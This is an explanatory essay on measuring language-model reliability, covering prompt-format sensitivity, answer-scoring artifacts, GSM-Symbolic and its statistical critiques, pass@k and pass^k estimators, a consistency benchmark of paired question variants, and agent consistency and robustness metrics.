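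In 2023, a trivial change in a prompt's layout could sharply lower a language model's accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote rules that turn one prompt format into others with the same meaning, for example by writing "PASSAGE" instead of "Passage" or changing the separator after it. They define performance spread as the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats. Testing every format on every question would take too many model runs, so their tool, FormatSpread, uses half of its runs to look for the best format and half to look for the worst.

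With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median gap was 7.5 points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. For GPT-3.5, tested on 320 formats, the median was 6.4 points and the largest gap was 56. Gaps remained large for larger models and for prompts with more worked examples. Changing the format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, it trailed by at least two points under another format about 14% of the time.

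Part of a typical gap could be noise. If a model were 70% accurate under all ten formats and its errors under different formats were unrelated, a test on 1,000 questions would still show a gap of about 4.5 points. Noise probably contributes less than that, because a model tends to get the same questions wrong under every format. Testing only ten formats also understates the gap, since a wider search would find better and worse ones. Neither problem explains the gaps of 50 points or more.

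Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that scoring methods also explain some of the large gaps. On multiple-choice questions, many evaluations check which option the model gives the highest probability and ignore what it writes. On open questions, they often look for exact wording. Either method can mark a model wrong even when its written answer is correct. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and had a second language model judge whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one.

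On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The judge also made the ranking of four open models more stable, raising the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. A judge isn't always necessary, because for mathematics problems a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave equally stable rankings.

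Sclar and colleagues had mostly scored answers by the probabilities of the options, so the same problem may have inflated their gaps. Their results still matter to a developer whose software accepts answers only in a fixed form, since a correct answer is useless if the software can't read it.

Individual answers were less stable than the averages. Human raters checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of questions, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, including questions the model always got wrong. The models ran without random sampling, so changing the template must have caused most of the differences in verdict. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity largely results from how answers are scored. Their conclusion is convincing for average accuracy, but whether a user who asks one question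 gets a right answer can still depend on how the prompt is laid out.

### The same problem with different numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, changed the content of questions instead of their layout. They took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. Filling in each template 50 times gave 50 test sets of 100 problems, all solved by the same steps as the originals. Accuracy on the best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and by about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Of 25 models, 21 did noticeably better on the original problems than on the average new set. The paper presents these results as evidence that language models match patterns from their training data and don't truly reason.

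A gap of 15 points between sets of 100 questions is no larger than chance would produce. Phi-3.5-mini answered 82.1% of the new problems correctly. If each answer independently had that chance of being right, the standard error for one set would be 3.8 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically differ by about 17 points. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* makes this argument with confidence intervals and finds that the observed variation is, if anything, smaller than expected. This is probably because every set contains one version of each template, so the sets have the same mix of easy and hard problems.

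The drop from the original problems to the new ones needs a separate explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models had seen the originals in training. A post in ICLR Blogposts points out that the new problems may also have harder sums. One original problem involved 62 toys, but its template used totals between 100 and 500. In a separate addition test, Phi-3.5-mini made more mistakes with larger numbers. From those results, the post estimates that the model would get all three sums in this problem right 82% of the time with the template's numbers and 87% with numbers closer to the original. Before rounding, the difference is 4.5 points, which is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points but comes from a single template.

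Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the open models. They tested whether the new versions were harder than the original, using a statistical model that lets each template have its own difficulty. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new problems had larger numbers overall than the originals, and when the researchers controlled for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. The other 12 models may still have had a small drop. With only 100 original problems, the standard error of a model's accuracy on them is about 3 to 4 points, so the test could easily miss a drop of that size.

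Larger changes to the problems caused clearer losses in later models. *GSM-SEM* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, on altered versions of GSM8K problems. Accuracy fell by 1% to 5% without a filter on the new versions, and by 12% to 14% with the strictest filter. However, the more a problem changes, the harder it is to rule out that the new version is simply more difficult.

### At least one run right, or all of them

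Most language models generate text partly at random, so a second run of the same prompt can give a different answer. For k runs of the same task, pass@k is the chance that at least one is right, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all are. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where every customer needs a correct result. pass@k is more useful when someone can check the results and keep a good one, as with code that comes with tests.

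The two measures separate agents that average accuracy can't tell apart:

| Agent | One run | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 99.8% | 41.0% |

Two runs are enough to show the connection with variance. If p is an agent's success rate on one task, its chance of succeeding twice is p². Averaged over tasks, this gives

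pass^2 = (average success rate)² + variance of the success rates between tasks

For the first agent, this is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, and for the second it is 0.64 + 0 = 0.64. At a given average accuracy, more spread between tasks therefore means less change between runs. It also means retries help less, since the first agent fails the same tasks every time.

To estimate either measure, a tester runs each task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the correct runs, c. With C(n, k) as the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, the estimates for the task are

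pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the tester averages them over all the tasks. Suppose an agent gets a task right in five of six runs, and k is 4. There are 15 ways to choose four runs, and five of them leave out the wrong one, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. pass@4 is 100%, because any four runs include a right one. Raising the success rate of 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%. That method overestimates pass^4 on average, because a lucky success rate raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

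In τ-bench, an agent handles requests such as returning a water bottle, using software tools that change a shop's database. Another language model plays the customer, so the conversation differs from run to run even when the request is the same. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single run, but its pass^8, the average chance of completing a task in all of eight runs, was about 25%. If its chance had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time.

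### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, a set of easy questions from November 2026, combines rewording with repetition. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout. Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models. Their main score for a family is the chance of 16 correct answers in a row, four on each prompt, which they calculate by multiplying the four prompts' pass^4 scores. A model that is right in every run on three of the prompts and in five of six runs on the fourth scores 33% for that family.

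The table compares this score with two predictions. The first assumes that all 16 answers are independent and that each one's chance of being correct equals the model's single-try accuracy. The second uses the model's measured pass^4 on single prompts and assumes only that the four prompts are independent.

| Model | Single try | 16 independent answers | 4 independent prompts | All 16 right, measured |
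|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 11% | 45% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 8% | 18.6% |

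All the models did much better than they would have if their errors were independent, because the errors were concentrated on a few prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate of 2.2% is equivalent to failing 12 of the 544 prompts on every run. If those 12 prompts were in 12 different families, the model would fail 12 of the 136 families and score 91%, close to its actual 92.4%. The same number of errors scattered at random over all the runs would make it fail about 30% of the families.

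Gemini 4 Carbon's errors were less concentrated. Its error rate is equivalent to failing 24 prompts every time, which would give a score of at least 82%. It scored 80.5% because some of its errors occurred in only some runs and so affected more prompts. Carbon would also gain more from retries than Astra. On a single prompt, Carbon's pass@4 was 97.0% and its pass^4 was 93.8%. For Astra the figures were 97.9% and 97.5%, so running it again hardly ever changed the result.

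Within a family, failing one prompt was only weak evidence that a model would fail the others. The top 12 models scored 2 to 8 points above the prediction for independent prompts. When one of these models made any error in a family, it failed on only one prompt in 61% to 85% of cases. Different models also tended to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong runs. Some variants are probably harder for models than their authors intended, even though reviewers had checked that they required the same reasoning.

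Kelly and colleagues argue that the best models rarely fail for lack of ability, since they get at least one of the 16 answers right in 99% to 100% of families. This is weak evidence, because a model that fails one variant every time can still meet that standard by answering any of the other three correctly. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in the main score came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs. The model seems to lack the ability to answer those prompts.

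Scores also depend on how many correct answers a benchmark requires, and requiring more can only lower them. A model that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would score 96% when four answers must all be correct, 85% with 16 and 37% with 100. A score of 80% on 16 answers therefore can't be compared with a score on a benchmark that requires eight. The right number of answers to require depends on how often a user will rely on the model without checking it.

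The questions are not typical easy questions either. The authors kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, and they selected the variants in a similar way. The results show that models fail on some easy questions, but not how often users meet such questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the authors had collected the questions, so the authors couldn't have picked questions because those models failed them. But newer models may share weaknesses with older ones from the same company.

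People make mistakes on these questions too. Individual raters without tools were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions in the final set, even after Kelly and colleagues removed any question that fewer than three of four raters solved. The researchers didn't test people on the variants or ask them the same question repeatedly, so nobody knows how people would score on all 16 answers.

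Letting a model reason longer before it answers helps with some errors. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following families, but only from 67% to 70% on families that test vision. Misread images caused about three quarters of all wrong answers, so for the best models, better vision would probably improve consistency more than longer reasoning would.

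### Chains and backups

The concentration of errors matters when a system combines several model calls. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each right 98% of the time, multiplying gives a success rate of 82%, but only if the errors are independent is this correct. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* advises against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence of independence, and cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

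When every step must succeed, shared failures make a system more reliable than multiplying the steps' success rates would suggest, as with the 16 answers in Humanity's First Exam. But shared failures make a system less reliable than independent ones would when one agent is a backup for another. For example, if two agents each fail on 10% of tasks and their errors are independent, both fail on 1% of tasks. If they always fail on the same tasks, both fail on 10%, so the backup doesn't help.

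### Consistency and robustness of agents

An agent can fail in more ways than a model that answers a question, because it takes many steps and depends on other software. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing and work with files. The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks, but they used only 26 because earlier research had found mistakes in the other 24.

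They ran each task five times under the same conditions. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

This measure is 1 when an agent always succeeds or always fails on a task, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails every task on every run therefore scores 1, as does an agent that always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and fails the rest. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task scores 0.36. The measure deliberately leaves out how often an agent succeeds, so it needs to be reported with accuracy, like the variance between hospitals.

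With only five runs, chance makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a true consistency of zero, but by chance it will get four or five matching results on some tasks, so it will score 0.2 on average. Chance also exaggerates the gap between groups, which makes a model look less robust than it is.

The measure also depends partly on accuracy. For an agent with average accuracy a, consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². At an accuracy of 10% or 90%, the minimum is 0.64, while at 50% it is zero. An agent that improves from 10% to 50% can therefore become less consistent because it now solves some tasks some of the time. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Another possible reason is that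 smaller models fail the hard tasks every time.

For robustness, they changed the conditions and divided the new accuracy by the original one, counting any result above 1 as 1. They did this for three kinds of change:

| Change | What they did |
|---|---|
| Faults | Made tools fail, for example by timing out, with a probability of 20% |
| Environment | Changed the names and formats of data, such as "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM" |
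| Wording | Used five paraphrases of each instruction, written by GPT-4o |

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% gets the same score, 0.9, as one whose accuracy falls from 40% to 36%, even though the first loses twice as many tasks. The score is also capped at 1, so chance can only lower the score of a perfectly robust agent.

Most models scored close to 1 when tested with faults and changes in the environment. Paraphrases lowered scores more, and their effect varied widely between models, especially on GAIA. An agent that slightly misunderstands a GAIA instruction may begin an entirely different web search, whereas τ-bench allows only a few sensible actions. Hua and colleagues had found that wording had little effect on average accuracy once a judge scored the answers, but they tested single answers. In a long task, a small difference at the start can lead to larger differences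 in later steps.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, which measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

How the score is built may explain some of this difference. Scores for faults and the environment make up two ninths of the total and had little room to rise because they were already near their maximum. Agents also score higher for taking the same steps in the same order on every run, which a user may not care about if the result is right. The results for outcome consistency alone are stronger evidence. It remained low across all the models, and even the newest didn't reliably improve on both benchmarks. The study used one agent design for each benchmark, and stronger models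 have come out since, so the trend may have changed.

### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Unless they are perfect, equally accurate agents can differ in how predictably they fail, and predictable failures are easier to fix or guard against. A model that was right every time would also be consistent across prompt wordings and repeated runs, so one could argue that developers should work on accuracy and let reliability follow. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for a perfect model, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep designing harder tasks.

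The reply is right about what could happen, but Humanity's First Exam gives the objection some support. Ranking its 18 models by single-try accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by all 16 answers. Only two pairs of adjacent models swap places, and the differences within each pair are well within the margin of error. On this benchmark, a buyer who wanted the most consistent model could have picked the one with the highest single-try accuracy.

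The buyer still couldn't have judged that model's consistency from ordinary accuracy. Given its 95.6% accuracy on a single try, Gemini 4 Carbon could have been right all 16 times on anywhere from below 49% to 95.6% of the questions, depending on how its errors were distributed. Consistency matters most when nobody checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable as a system that acts alone.
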